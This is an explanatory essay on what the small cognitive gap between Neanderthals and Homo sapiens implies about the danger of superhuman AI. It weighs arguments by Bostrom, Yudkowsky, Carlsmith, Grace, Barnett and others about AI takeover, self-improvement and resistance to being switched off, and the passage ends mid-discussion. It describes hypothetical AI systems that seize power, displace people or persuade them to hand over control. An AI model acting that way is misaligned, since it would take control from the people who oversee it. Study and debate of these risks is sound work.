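# What the small cognitive gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens implies about the danger of superhuman AI

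## The Neanderthal comparison and the two conclusions drawn from it

Neanderthals were human hunter-gatherers who lived in western Eurasia from about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago. They disappeared as a separate people after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) spread into their territory from Africa. Many researchers now think the two populations had similar minds. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) cite the episode because it is the closest known case of one intelligent human population giving way to another. It supports two opposite conclusions. If a slight mental edge was enough to displace the Neanderthals, an AI far more capable than people might be overwhelming. Or perhaps the mental difference was too small to have decided the outcome, in which case the episode is poor evidence about large differences in ability.

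### The replacement

Genetic evidence suggests that the Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* lineages began to diverge about 600,000 years ago, according to *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens*, a study of the fossil and genetic records. Neanderthals then evolved mostly in Eurasia and *Homo sapiens* mostly in Africa. The review *Neandertals revised* concludes that the biological and cultural gaps between them were probably smaller than scholars once believed. In *We Are the Neanderthals*, Pinheiro (2026) disputes the old picture of Neanderthals as brutes, pointing out that they controlled fire, made sophisticated tools, hunted dangerous animals and cared for injured companions.

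About 60,000 years ago, modern humans left Africa in the migration that eventually took them to most of the world. Their main expansion in Europe began around 41,000 years ago, and archaeologists trace it through a new style of toolmaking, the Aurignacian. Fossils from Apidima Cave in Greece suggest that some modern humans had reached Europe more than 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals still lived there some 160,000 years later, so the arrival of modern humans did not by itself lead to the Neanderthals' replacement.

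Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) report in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens* that recent fossil finds suggest the final overlap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens in Europe lasted as much as 5,000 to 6,000 years. For France and northern Spain, they estimate 1,400 to 2,900 years. Archaeologists are unlikely ever to find the first modern human in a region or the last Neanderthal, so Djakovic and colleagues used a statistical method that infers the probable endpoints from the dates of known finds.

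The timing varied from place to place. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* presents 46 new radiocarbon dates from 13 sites in northern Spain. The Mousterian, the older Neanderthal toolkit, had disappeared from that region by 47,900 to 45,100 years ago, while the Aurignacian appeared only between 43,300 and 40,500 years ago. The last Neanderthals are harder to date. Harris and Nielsen (2017), in *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?*, mention radiocarbon studies suggesting that Neanderthals lived in Asia as recently as 24,000 years ago, though most accounts put their disappearance at about 40,000 years ago.

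Neanderthals and modern humans also interbred, beginning roughly 50,500 years ago, and Neanderthal DNA makes up about 1.7 percent of modern European genomes, 1.8 percent of Asian ones and close to 0.5 percent of African ones, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?*. One 40,000-year-old skeleton from Romania belonged to a person with a Neanderthal great-great-great-great-grandparent. Harris and Nielsen estimate that there were about ten modern humans for every Neanderthal during the period of interbreeding, and they raise the possibility that the Neanderthals never truly died off but were absorbed into the larger population. "Replacement" therefore doesn't have to mean extermination, only that modern humans ended up with the territory and Neanderthals ceased to exist as a distinct group.

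Why this happened is still in dispute. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, sort more than a dozen hypotheses into three groups. Some researchers blame competition with modern humans, who may have had a mental, technical, social, economic or physical advantage. Others think Neanderthal groups were too small and scattered to last, with or without competitors. Others point to the environment, including unstable climate and new diseases. Vaesen and colleagues asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, to rate the contribution of each factor from 0 to 6. Population size had the highest mean rating, at 4.44. Cognitive advantage averaged 2.19, below social advantage (3.19) and technological advantage (2.60). These ratings are opinions, and respondents disagreed widely about cognitive advantage.

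### Why people compare AI with a new species

In this debate, superhuman AI means a system that outperforms people across mental work in general. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it outperforms them only at arithmetic. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on artificial general intelligence, describes a system much better than people at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave a stricter definition in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), where he described superintelligence as computers "vastly smarter than us in every way".

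Tegmark bases his case for fearing superhuman AI on biology. Humans keep tigers in zoos because humans are smarter. Humans were also smarter than the Neanderthals, he says, and "that's why things didn't go so well for them". He therefore wants people to think of superintelligence as a new robot species rather than another technology like the internet. A contributor to the online discussion *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* extends the pattern to seven million years, during which the human line outlasted every other highly social ape with a brain above about 400 cubic centimetres.

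AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk) puts the general argument in three steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control over the future, and most of its value will be lost. AI will be that species. The argument doesn't require AI to be alive. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that similar caution would apply to creating a new biological agent, human or otherwise, that was much more intelligent than its makers, just as chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had had the choice.

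Carlsmith has doubts about the simple version, however. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice, and "intelligence" may not be the best explanation of human control. AI Impacts lists a similar objection about elephants and moths, and a more serious one that human dominance may come much more from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts than from the individual brain.

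This objection makes Neanderthals a more useful comparison than chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the lead humans gained over chimpanzees through symbolic language and technology that builds on itself is in an important sense "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is no guide to the gap between humans and AI. Neanderthals already had tools, fire and an organized social life, so comparing them with modern humans leaves out most of the jump from ape to human. It comes closer to the relevant question of how a difference in intelligence matters between two parties that can both already think, plan and build.

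### The two readings

A *cognitive gap* is the average difference in individual mental ability between two populations. If the typical modern human could plan a hunt five steps ahead and the typical Neanderthal four, that would be a cognitive gap. A *capability gap* is the difference in what two groups can get done, which depends on numbers, tools, knowledge and coordination as well as individual ability. Ten bands that share news of the herds may do better than a lone band whose members are equally clever, which would be a capability gap without a cognitive gap.

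The argument that a slight edge sufficed combines Tegmark's explanation of what happened to the Neanderthals with the idea that small changes in a mind can have huge effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) illustrated this idea in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, too few for complicated new machinery to evolve. Bostrom inferred that "relatively minor changes" had led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that further changes to the substrate of thought could also have enormous consequences.

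1. The cognitive gap between modern humans and Neanderthals was small.
2. That small gap caused modern humans to replace the Neanderthals.
3. If a small gap is enough for one population to replace another, a much larger gap in the same direction is more than enough.
4. Superhuman AI would exceed people by much more than modern humans exceeded Neanderthals.
5. Therefore superhuman AI would be able to displace people, and people could do little to stop it.

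The second reading begins with an inference that already appears in popular science reporting. The headline of IFLScience's *Neanderthals Were Likely Just As Smart As Us* goes on to say that their extinction probably had nothing to do with intelligence. Carried over to AI, the argument becomes:

1. The cognitive gap between modern humans and Neanderthals was small.
2. So small a gap did not cause the replacement. Numbers, links between groups, climate, disease or chance did.
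3. An outcome that intelligence did not cause is not evidence about what greater intelligence can do.
4. Therefore the replacement is weak evidence about what a large capability gap between AI and people would do.

Both arguments start from a small cognitive gap but differ on whether it caused the replacement. Anthropologists are split on the same point. In Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, Tom Schoenemann of Indiana University doubts that anyone would detect a mental difference if Neanderthals were alive today, and suspects that they merged with a vastly larger population through interbreeding. Naomichi Ogihara of the University of Tokyo agrees that interbreeding played a part, but thinks a full explanation also needs an intelligence gap, however tiny, since a small average difference could matter over many generations. If the gap was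 one of several causes, neither argument's second premise is right as stated.

The second reading's conclusion is also modest, since it removes one reason to think superhuman AI is dangerous but gives no reason to think it is safe. The argument may also be weak where it moves from intelligence to capability. If modern humans prevailed because they were more numerous and better connected, then a capability gap did decide the outcome, and AI might have the same kind of advantage. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are far easier to copy than brains and can exchange information more easily.

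Researchers often express the difference between two group averages as an *effect size*, measured in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) use the shape of the braincase to predict a cognitive effect size of 0.14 SD or less between Neanderthals and the modern humans of their time. On an IQ-type scale, where one SD is 15 points, 0.14 SD is about two points. If scores follow a bell curve and the difference favours modern humans, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 times in 100.

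A difference barely noticeable between individuals can still matter if it changes how fast a population grows. A *selective advantage*, s, is the proportion by which one population outgrows another per generation. If the two start at a ratio of R, the ratio after t generations is R × (1 + s)^t. An advantage of 1 percent (s = 0.01) that lasts for 200 generations, or 5,000 years at 25 years each, multiplies the ratio by about 7.3. This arithmetic makes Ogihara's suggestion possible but does not show that it is true, because the formula gives no way to convert an effect size in intelligence into a value of s. The advantage also need not be mental. Harris and Nielsen calculate that long inbreeding had left Neanderthals at least 40 percent less fit (less successful at leaving descendants) than the modern humans they met.

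*Neutral drift* here means a change in population shares through chance and migration alone, with no advantage on either side. Geneticists often use "drift" only for chance and count migration separately. Pinheiro describes a 2025 model by Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini in which small groups from a much larger modern human population keep arriving and interbreeding with Neanderthals until no distinct Neanderthal population remains. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, this could have happened within as little as 10,000 years.

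*Cumulative culture*, finally, is knowledge and technique that people pass on and add to over generations, beyond what one person could invent. The rifle is a product of it, since even a gifted hunter could not work out the metallurgy, chemistry and machining from scratch. Because of cumulative culture, two populations with equally good minds can end up with very unequal powers.

### Could, would and how fast

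Discussions of AI often conflate three questions: whether a more capable party could displace another, whether it would want to, and how fast the change would come. The two readings of the Neanderthal comparison differ only on the first.

An AI's abilities do not determine its goals, and careful arguments for AI danger treat the two separately. Bostrom stresses that a highly intelligent system need not have goals that people would find worthwhile. Ngo starts from the premise that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, then argues on other grounds that those AIs will pursue large-scale goals that by default conflict with what people want. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise opens the basic case with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Grace's reasons for this claim, such as the economic value of goal-directed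 behaviour, do not involve Neanderthals.

The replacement of the Neanderthals offers little evidence about motive anyway. Pinheiro sees no convincing evidence that modern humans systematically exterminated them, and a population can lose its hunting grounds or be absorbed into a larger one without anyone intending it. Someone could therefore fully accept the first reading and still think the danger is slight because AI systems will want what people want. But they would need to explain why AI systems could not displace people as a side effect.

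The Neanderthals' slow disappearance is not a reason to expect an AI takeover to be slow. The 5,000 or 6,000 years of overlap in Europe amount to some 200 or more human generations. The pace depended on how quickly people have children and move across a continent, and neither limit applies to software. Bostrom observes that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times a second. This doesn't prove that an AI takeover would be quick, because factories and power stations take time to build and laws take time to change.

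## The case that a slight edge was enough and a large one would be overwhelming

In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom used the Neanderthals to answer people who think they could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He asked, "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" Both had reason to, and humans do have an off switch, as Bostrom showed by pretending to choke. He answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than we are.

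The first reading combines two claims, that a small mental edge caused modern humans to replace the Neanderthals and that a larger edge works at least as reliably as a small one.

### From a small edge to a large one

The usual evidence for the claim about the Neanderthals is that they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' main arrival. IFLScience notes that people have taken this speed as support for the theory that superior cognition let modern humans outcompete them. But modern humans could also have replaced them quickly through larger numbers.

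The NESS (2022), the New England Skeptical Society's website, discusses a gene whose modern human version produces more neurons than the common Neanderthal version, especially in the frontal cortex. The post describes Neanderthals as very smart but says modern humans had an intellectual edge, though it grants that the gene alone doesn't explain the outcome.

Ogihara suggests that a slight edge in every hunt and hard winter could add up over many generations, so the claim, at its strongest, doesn't depend on Neanderthals having been unintelligent.

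The growth formula from the previous section shows why a larger edge should do better. Suppose modern humans go from being outnumbered ten to one by Neanderthals to outnumbering them ten to one, a hundredfold change in the ratio. With a selective advantage of 1 percent per generation, this takes about 463 generations, or 11,600 years. With an advantage of 10 percent, it takes about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. A larger advantage also leaves less time for a run of bad luck to reverse the result.

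However, the formula describes growth rates, not intelligence. A larger cognitive gap gives a larger selective advantage only if extra intelligence keeps bringing extra success in competition, and if the two sides are competing because they need the same land, food or energy. These assumptions are reasonable for two populations of hunters in Ice Age Europe, but they need a separate argument for AI.

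### The second species argument

AI Impacts sets out the general case in three steps. Its name, the "second species argument", comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo attributes human control of the world to people's ability to coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and expects AIs to become better than people at the tasks people use to gain and keep that control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

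AI Impacts uses land as an example of dominance. When humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, the humans usually get their way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the AI version of this the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines with substantially greater intelligence.

Defenders of the argument can answer the objection that human dominance comes more from culture than from the individual brain by saying that culture itself comes from brains. In a passage that Thought Economics reproduces, Bostrom credits human brains, rather than muscles or teeth, with complex social organization and the accumulation of technical advances. On this view, intelligence could still be the underlying cause even if modern humans beat the Neanderthals with better tools and wider networks.

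That reply works only if better minds gave modern humans their better tools and networks. Cumulative culture can also produce unequal tools in groups with equally good minds, so anyone defending the reply has to show that a mental difference came first.

The argument can also become circular. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, considers the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and remarks that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means whatever brings success, then modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals simply because they prevailed, and their replacement of Neanderthals can't also be evidence that intelligence brings success. The first reading therefore needs a measure of mental ability that doesn't depend on who won.

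### Yudkowsky's argument from the evolution of the brain

Even if intelligence did decide the outcome, gains in intelligence might become so hard to achieve that no AI ever gets far beyond people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to answer this worry with evidence from human evolution. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own intelligence.

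He illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear reactor. The chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces more than one. Similarly, an AI's self-improvement may sustain itself if each improvement makes enough further improvements possible, but stall if each one takes far more effort than the last.

Yudkowsky thinks the history of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) counts against the idea that gains in intelligence would fizzle out. He puts the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a small brain, to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at about 1.8 million. If better brains had become ten times harder to evolve at each stage, the later step should have taken much longer. He anticipates the objection that these are arbitrary points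 on the fossil record, and replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes suitable for speech all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which in humans is about 20 percent of the body's total. A mutation might allow the same thinking for 19 percent. If more thinking had brought little benefit, natural selection should have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so for much of that time extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

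Yudkowsky also infers from the mathematics of how mutations spread that the benefit of each improvement to the brain can't have shrunk very far, because brain evolution would then have nearly stopped. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a proportion s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 3 percent benefit in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is about 875 generations. For a 0.1 percent benefit, the chance falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to roughly 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years.

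This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence reaches a limit just below the human level. It is less useful for understanding the Neanderthals, for reasons Yudkowsky partly acknowledges. He notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans and were close enough relatives for this to matter. He concludes that very recent evolution probably did not select strongly for larger brains in themselves. In a footnote, he also allows that the benefits of more thinking, or of more brain tissue, may have levelled off significantly.

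So the evidence for steady returns is weakest for the period when Neanderthals and modern humans lived apart. Yudkowsky can still argue that modern humans had better "algorithms", meaning better ways of organizing thought in a brain of a given size. He already attributes most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to algorithms. But this is only a possibility, because skulls show us the size and shape of a brain and much less about how well it worked.

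The Neanderthals also complicate another of his arguments. He reasons that if better minds had become steadily harder to evolve, trailing species should have had time to catch up with the leader, and a single intelligent species far ahead of all others would be surprising. Humans are far ahead today, but until about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals were nearly their equals. The Neanderthals are an imperfect counterexample, because the two lineages separated only about 600,000 years ago and shared most of their earlier gains. Still, the gap between humans and other living animals looks as wide as it does partly because humans' closest rivals are extinct.

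Yudkowsky cautions that in some contests a small mental advantage brings an outsized reward. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems smartest, for example, someone who is slightly smarter gets far more mates. He would discount gains of this kind when thinking about AI, since an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being only slightly better than its rivals. The replacement of the Neanderthals may have been a contest of this kind, in which a slightly stronger side eventually got all the territory. That would support the claim that a small edge can be enough, but it would also make the completeness of the victory weak evidence of how much more a greater mind can do.

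### Later versions of the argument

The 2013 paper is now dated. It suggested that a self-improving AI might learn to predict protein structures shortly before it built molecular machines and outgrew human control. AlphaFold, a specialized program, has since largely solved protein structure prediction, and neither of these things followed. The paper also predicted that better algorithms would matter much more than bigger computers, but much of the later progress came from increases in size. One model series grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in about four years.

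Those figures come from *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The supplement emphasizes thresholds more than steady returns. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, but human brains are three or four times larger, and humans have no special "engineering" module that would explain why only they reached the moon. Ancestral brains "just kept getting slightly bigger and slightly better", until there was a giant gap in ability. The supplement argues that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AIs, and that nobody knows how close current systems are to the next threshold.

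*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares a superintelligence defeating humanity to a chess program defeating a champion. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard intelligence as the special power that made humans dominant, and expect a greater intelligence to take over that role. They also think that an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" could outcompete humanity, because it could think faster, work without breaks and copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood.

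Neither the supplement's discussion of thresholds nor the AI Frontiers summary mentions Neanderthals. The first discusses chimpanzees and early hominids, and the second uses the example of orangutans, which lose their forests to people who bear them no ill will. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes closer in a 2025 blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he recalls Yudkowsky warning for decades that AI would do something like "what humans did to the earlier hominids". But that is Aaronson's paraphrase, and it doesn't name the Neanderthals or say that their minds were only slightly weaker. The argument from a slight edge extends Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and this evidence doesn't justify attributing it to them.

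It's unclear whether the extension fits. If big effects come from crossing thresholds, a small mental difference matters enormously only when it spans one, and may otherwise matter very little. Either modern humans had crossed some threshold that Neanderthals had not, in which case researchers should look for it, or both were on the same side and the replacement needs another explanation.

The broader case is also disputed. Vinding points out that the qualitative leap separating humans from chimpanzees did not come soon after their ancestors diverged, which makes it harder to attribute the leap to brain growth alone. The gains from communication may also have been one-time, a possibility Yudkowsky discussed at length in 2013. Aaronson, who now wants governments to be more cautious about AI, still suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to remake the world in days.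 Lawfare's review of the book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### An exchange about Neanderthals and AI takeover

Neanderthals came up directly in July 2024, in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Carlsmith argues that classic arguments for AI danger depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover would be harder than that, an AI has to weigh the risk of failure against what it could gain by behaving well.

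Matthew Barnett, one of the commenters, went further. He argued that war is costly and risky, and that an AI that wanted resources could sell its labour and accumulate wealth lawfully. AIs would not necessarily unite against people, and future wars might set one coalition of humans and AIs against another. Barnett accepted that AIs might be more intelligent than people and have different values, but he thought compromise and trade would usually serve them better than conquest.

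Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations had applied to the Neanderthals. Violence against them was risky because they had every reason to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided that risk. No single human was in control, and modern humans probably often fought one another. Yet the Neanderthals went extinct, in Grunewald's view largely because of what modern humans did. Grunewald added that AIs might compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might grow much faster, as the modern human population probably had. An AI takeover therefore need not be a single violent event.

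This is probably the best use of the Neanderthal case in the debate. The case is a counterexample to the idea that a weaker population is safe as long as war would be damaging, trade is possible and its opponent is divided, and one counterexample can be enough to refute that idea. This argument assumes that modern humans caused the extinction, which some researchers dispute. The case is also a weak test of Barnett's point about lawful trade, because there is no sign that the two populations shared courts, contracts or property rights.

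In reply, Barnett agreed that AI is risky and called it clearly true that when two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence. But Barnett rejected the stronger claim, which many people worried about AI seem to hold, that the more intelligent population will *by default* develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values. Barnett had argued earlier that if differing values were enough to produce violent takeovers, history should contain far more of them.

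A single extinction can't establish what usually happens when populations of unequal ability meet. We would also need to know how often both survived. Neanderthal history includes at least one possible case. Modern humans seem to have reached Greece more than 200,000 years ago and did not replace the Neanderthals, although those early arrivals may have been very few.

Barnett also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was "rather weak". This doubt undermines the argument from a slight mental edge, which depends on modern humans having won because of a mental difference, but not Grunewald's counterexample, which works just as well if they won through numbers and coordination.

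## The case that intelligence did not decide the outcome

Barnett doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent than Homo sapiens. If the mental difference was tiny, something else probably explains why Neanderthals disappeared.

Neanderthals and Homo sapiens were nearly equal in intelligence (about two IQ points apart at most, if the 2026 brain study is right) and differed in many other ways, so we should examine those other differences before crediting intelligence with the outcome. Similarly, if patients who took 102 milligrams of a drug did far better than patients who took 100, doctors would check whether the first group was younger or healthier before crediting the extra 2 milligrams.

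### A modest version and a bold one

The modest version of the second reading is that we can learn little about AI from the replacement of Neanderthals. The bold version is that intelligence is generally a weak source of power. If that were true, it would be reassuring, because even an AI far more intelligent than people would have trouble displacing them.

The bold version needs the extra premise that the mental gap between Neanderthals and modern humans was large enough for their contest to be a fair test, so that if intelligence were a strong source of power, its effect would have been obvious. But the second reading starts from the claim that the gap was very small, and the smaller the gap, the less the contest can show about the power of intelligence either way. A match between two equally rated chess players may be decided by who slept badly, but it doesn't follow that skill matters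 little in chess.

The bold version therefore needs evidence from other cases, in which one side was much more intelligent and still failed to gain control. Even then, it is reassuring only if AI would lack whatever did decide the outcome, such as greater numbers.

The modest version has a weak point too, because a small gap can still be a cause if its effects add up over many generations. But it doesn't depend on intelligence having played no part. If nobody can tell whether a cognitive advantage, population size or luck made the difference, the replacement of Neanderthals is poor evidence about intelligence.

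### Inferring inferiority from extinction

Part of the case for a mental edge may also rest on circular reasoning. Peeters and Zwart (2020), in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, argue that many researchers assume modern humans must have been superior in some way because they survived and the Neanderthals did not. These researchers then look for the superior trait and use it to explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. Peeters and Zwart based this view on how scientists write about Neanderthals in papers, books and memoirs, not on fossils.

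Their clearest example is diet. Some researchers argued that Neanderthals lived mainly on large animals and were bad at switching to small ones such as rabbits, so the more flexible modern humans outcompeted them when large game disappeared. Later work suggested that Neanderthals instead changed their diet with the local environment, while modern humans kept theirs stable. Researchers then treated the stable diet as the advantage and proposed that better technology had freed modern humans from the limits of their surroundings. Opposite findings were both used to explain why modern humans were superior.

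The search for a decisive difference has also continued despite disappointing results. The geneticist Svante Pääbo set out to sequence the Neanderthal genome, hoping to find the few changes that distinguish modern humans. He eventually accepted that even a complete list of genetic differences would not be enough to identify the decisive difference, but he kept asking which biological features had made modern humans special.

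Some archaeologists make similar complaints about their own field. Peeters and Zwart describe a double standard in which researchers presume that modern humans had an ability until evidence shows otherwise, but require evidence before crediting Neanderthals with the same ability. They cite a 2014 review in which Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks examined claims that only modern humans had complex language, projectile weapons, traps, varied diets and extensive social networks, and found the evidence for each claim inconclusive.

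The charge of circularity is fair, but it doesn't show that the two populations were equally intelligent. A biased search can still find a real difference, and the disappearance of a population is some evidence that it had a disadvantage. Suppose you are 50 percent confident that modern humans had a mental edge. You think they were 90 percent likely to replace the Neanderthals if they had one, and 60 percent likely if they didn't, since numbers or disease might have been enough. Learning that the replacement happened should raise your confidence from 50 to 60 percent. This inference is legitimate but weak, and it becomes circular if you then cite your higher confidence as independent evidence that intelligence caused the replacement.

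Peeters and Zwart also have a preference. They suggest that researchers treat Neanderthals and modern humans as basically equal from the start, and they argue that people need new stories about connectedness during an ecological crisis. That may be a good reason to write differently about Neanderthals, but it is not evidence about their minds.

### Grace's evidence that intelligence is not overwhelming

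Grace's 2022 critique offers the kind of evidence that would support the bold version. Part of it addresses the claim that AI systems could gradually gain control of the future because they are more intelligent than people. Grace objects that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness also help people gain power, and sees no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh disadvantages in all of these.

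Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats and don't obviously have more control over their environment. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but only slightly. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace also notes that many people who succeed through mental ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use it to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich or famous. She allows that this might only reflect which fields give most of their rewards to a few stars.

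Elephants and gnats are not a very good test of whether intelligence decides which species wins, because they hardly compete for anything. A species has little reason to displace another if the two don't want the same food or space. Contests over land, which humans usually win, are a fairer test.

An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, about 14 times the largest gap between Neanderthals and modern humans consistent with the 2026 brain study. If earnings rise in a straight line with IQ, that smaller gap is worth $420 to $1,300 a year, or 0.8 to 2.6 percent of a $50,000 income. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single career, but by the growth formula, a reproductive advantage of that size could eventually decide a contest between populations. Earning money is very different from raising children, though, so we can't infer from this calculation how the Neanderthals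 fared.

Grace anticipates the objection that people are too similar in ability for comparisons among them to be informative. She replies that the human range is often wide, as in chess. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, about 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but world champion level only in 1997.

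Chess also supports the other side. A player with a 400-point Elo lead should score about 91 percent, so skill is a nearly overwhelming advantage when both players start with the same pieces. Grace argues that people and AI systems would not start out equal, because people already own the property, hold the votes and run the armies. Expecting AI to win anyway requires believing that the more intelligent side will gain power even when its rival begins with more of everything else. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that power tends to bring more power, and Grace doubts both.

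She describes what the world might look like if she is right. In that world, many AI systems pursue their own goals, but they can't own property or vote, nobody pays them, and people generally distrust them. The main danger is that they are very persuasive and might talk people into giving them power.

### Replies to Grace

A reader commenting on Grace's essay noted that studies of intelligence and income usually stop at an IQ of about 130. The people who earn the most and hold a disproportionate share of economic power may well have higher IQs than that. An AI slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human might also make many new discoveries, a different kind of advantage from a higher salary. The reader offered no data for IQs above 130, so the comment identifies a gap in Grace's evidence but does not refute the argument.

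Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think Grace asks the wrong question by focusing on AI that is only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and they don't address her examples one by one. They expect people to keep building more capable systems, because people will keep wanting things that are hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. They expect some of these systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity, even if the first slightly superhuman ones can't.

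This is a strong reply to the bold version, since a modest return to an extra 30 IQ points is weak evidence about an AI whose advantage keeps growing. But it doesn't settle the matter, because people might also get better at controlling AI, and might use some AI systems to keep others in check. The outcome would then depend on whether AI's advantage or humanity's defences improved faster.

Grace also objects that the basic case for AI danger would apply to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual could, yet people mostly keep them under control. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation contains relatively few people, who coordinate imperfectly, and that it can't increase its abilities as far as an AI system can. If they are right, the history of corporations is reassuring only about powerful organizations that still depend on human workers.

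Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another reply, is more pessimistic and rates all three parts of the basic case as likely, including the claim that AI will be able to overpower humanity.

### Separating intelligence from power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that discussions of AI's impact should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. They attribute human power to tools more than to raw intelligence, and they consider the idea of "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, incoherent.

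Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power. An AI might be able to produce an excellent plan for running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it or follows the plan. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, they look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety because they don't assume that greater capability inevitably leads to greater power, as people who worry about superintelligence tend to. They expect people and organizations to keep control, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

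If they are right, this gives the bold version a reason it otherwise lacks for why even a very large advantage in intelligence might not lead to control. But that reason comes from modern institutions, and the Neanderthal case doesn't support it. Neanderthals had no way to decide how much power modern humans would have, because modern humans arrived with their own tools and allies. The distinction between intelligence and power does fit the replacement well, much like the one between a cognitive gap and a capability gap. It doesn't settle whether AI systems will acquire power of their own or only add to the power of the people who use them.

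*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they may be right about how slowly new technology spreads, but argues that we can infer little from slow adoption about what the world will look like in 50 years. If energy is cheap, AI can replace human intelligence and humanoid robots can do all human labour, there may be no jobs left for people to move into. People might then supervise AI in name only, because they would depend on the systems they were supposed to control.

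### Revived Neanderthals

Seven months before the exchange with Grunewald, Barnett used Neanderthals in a thought experiment in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), an Effective Altruism (EA) Forum discussion that Barnett started. In the scenario, people bring back the Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than modern humans, and integrate them into society. Their numbers grow until they could defeat the rest of humanity if they united.

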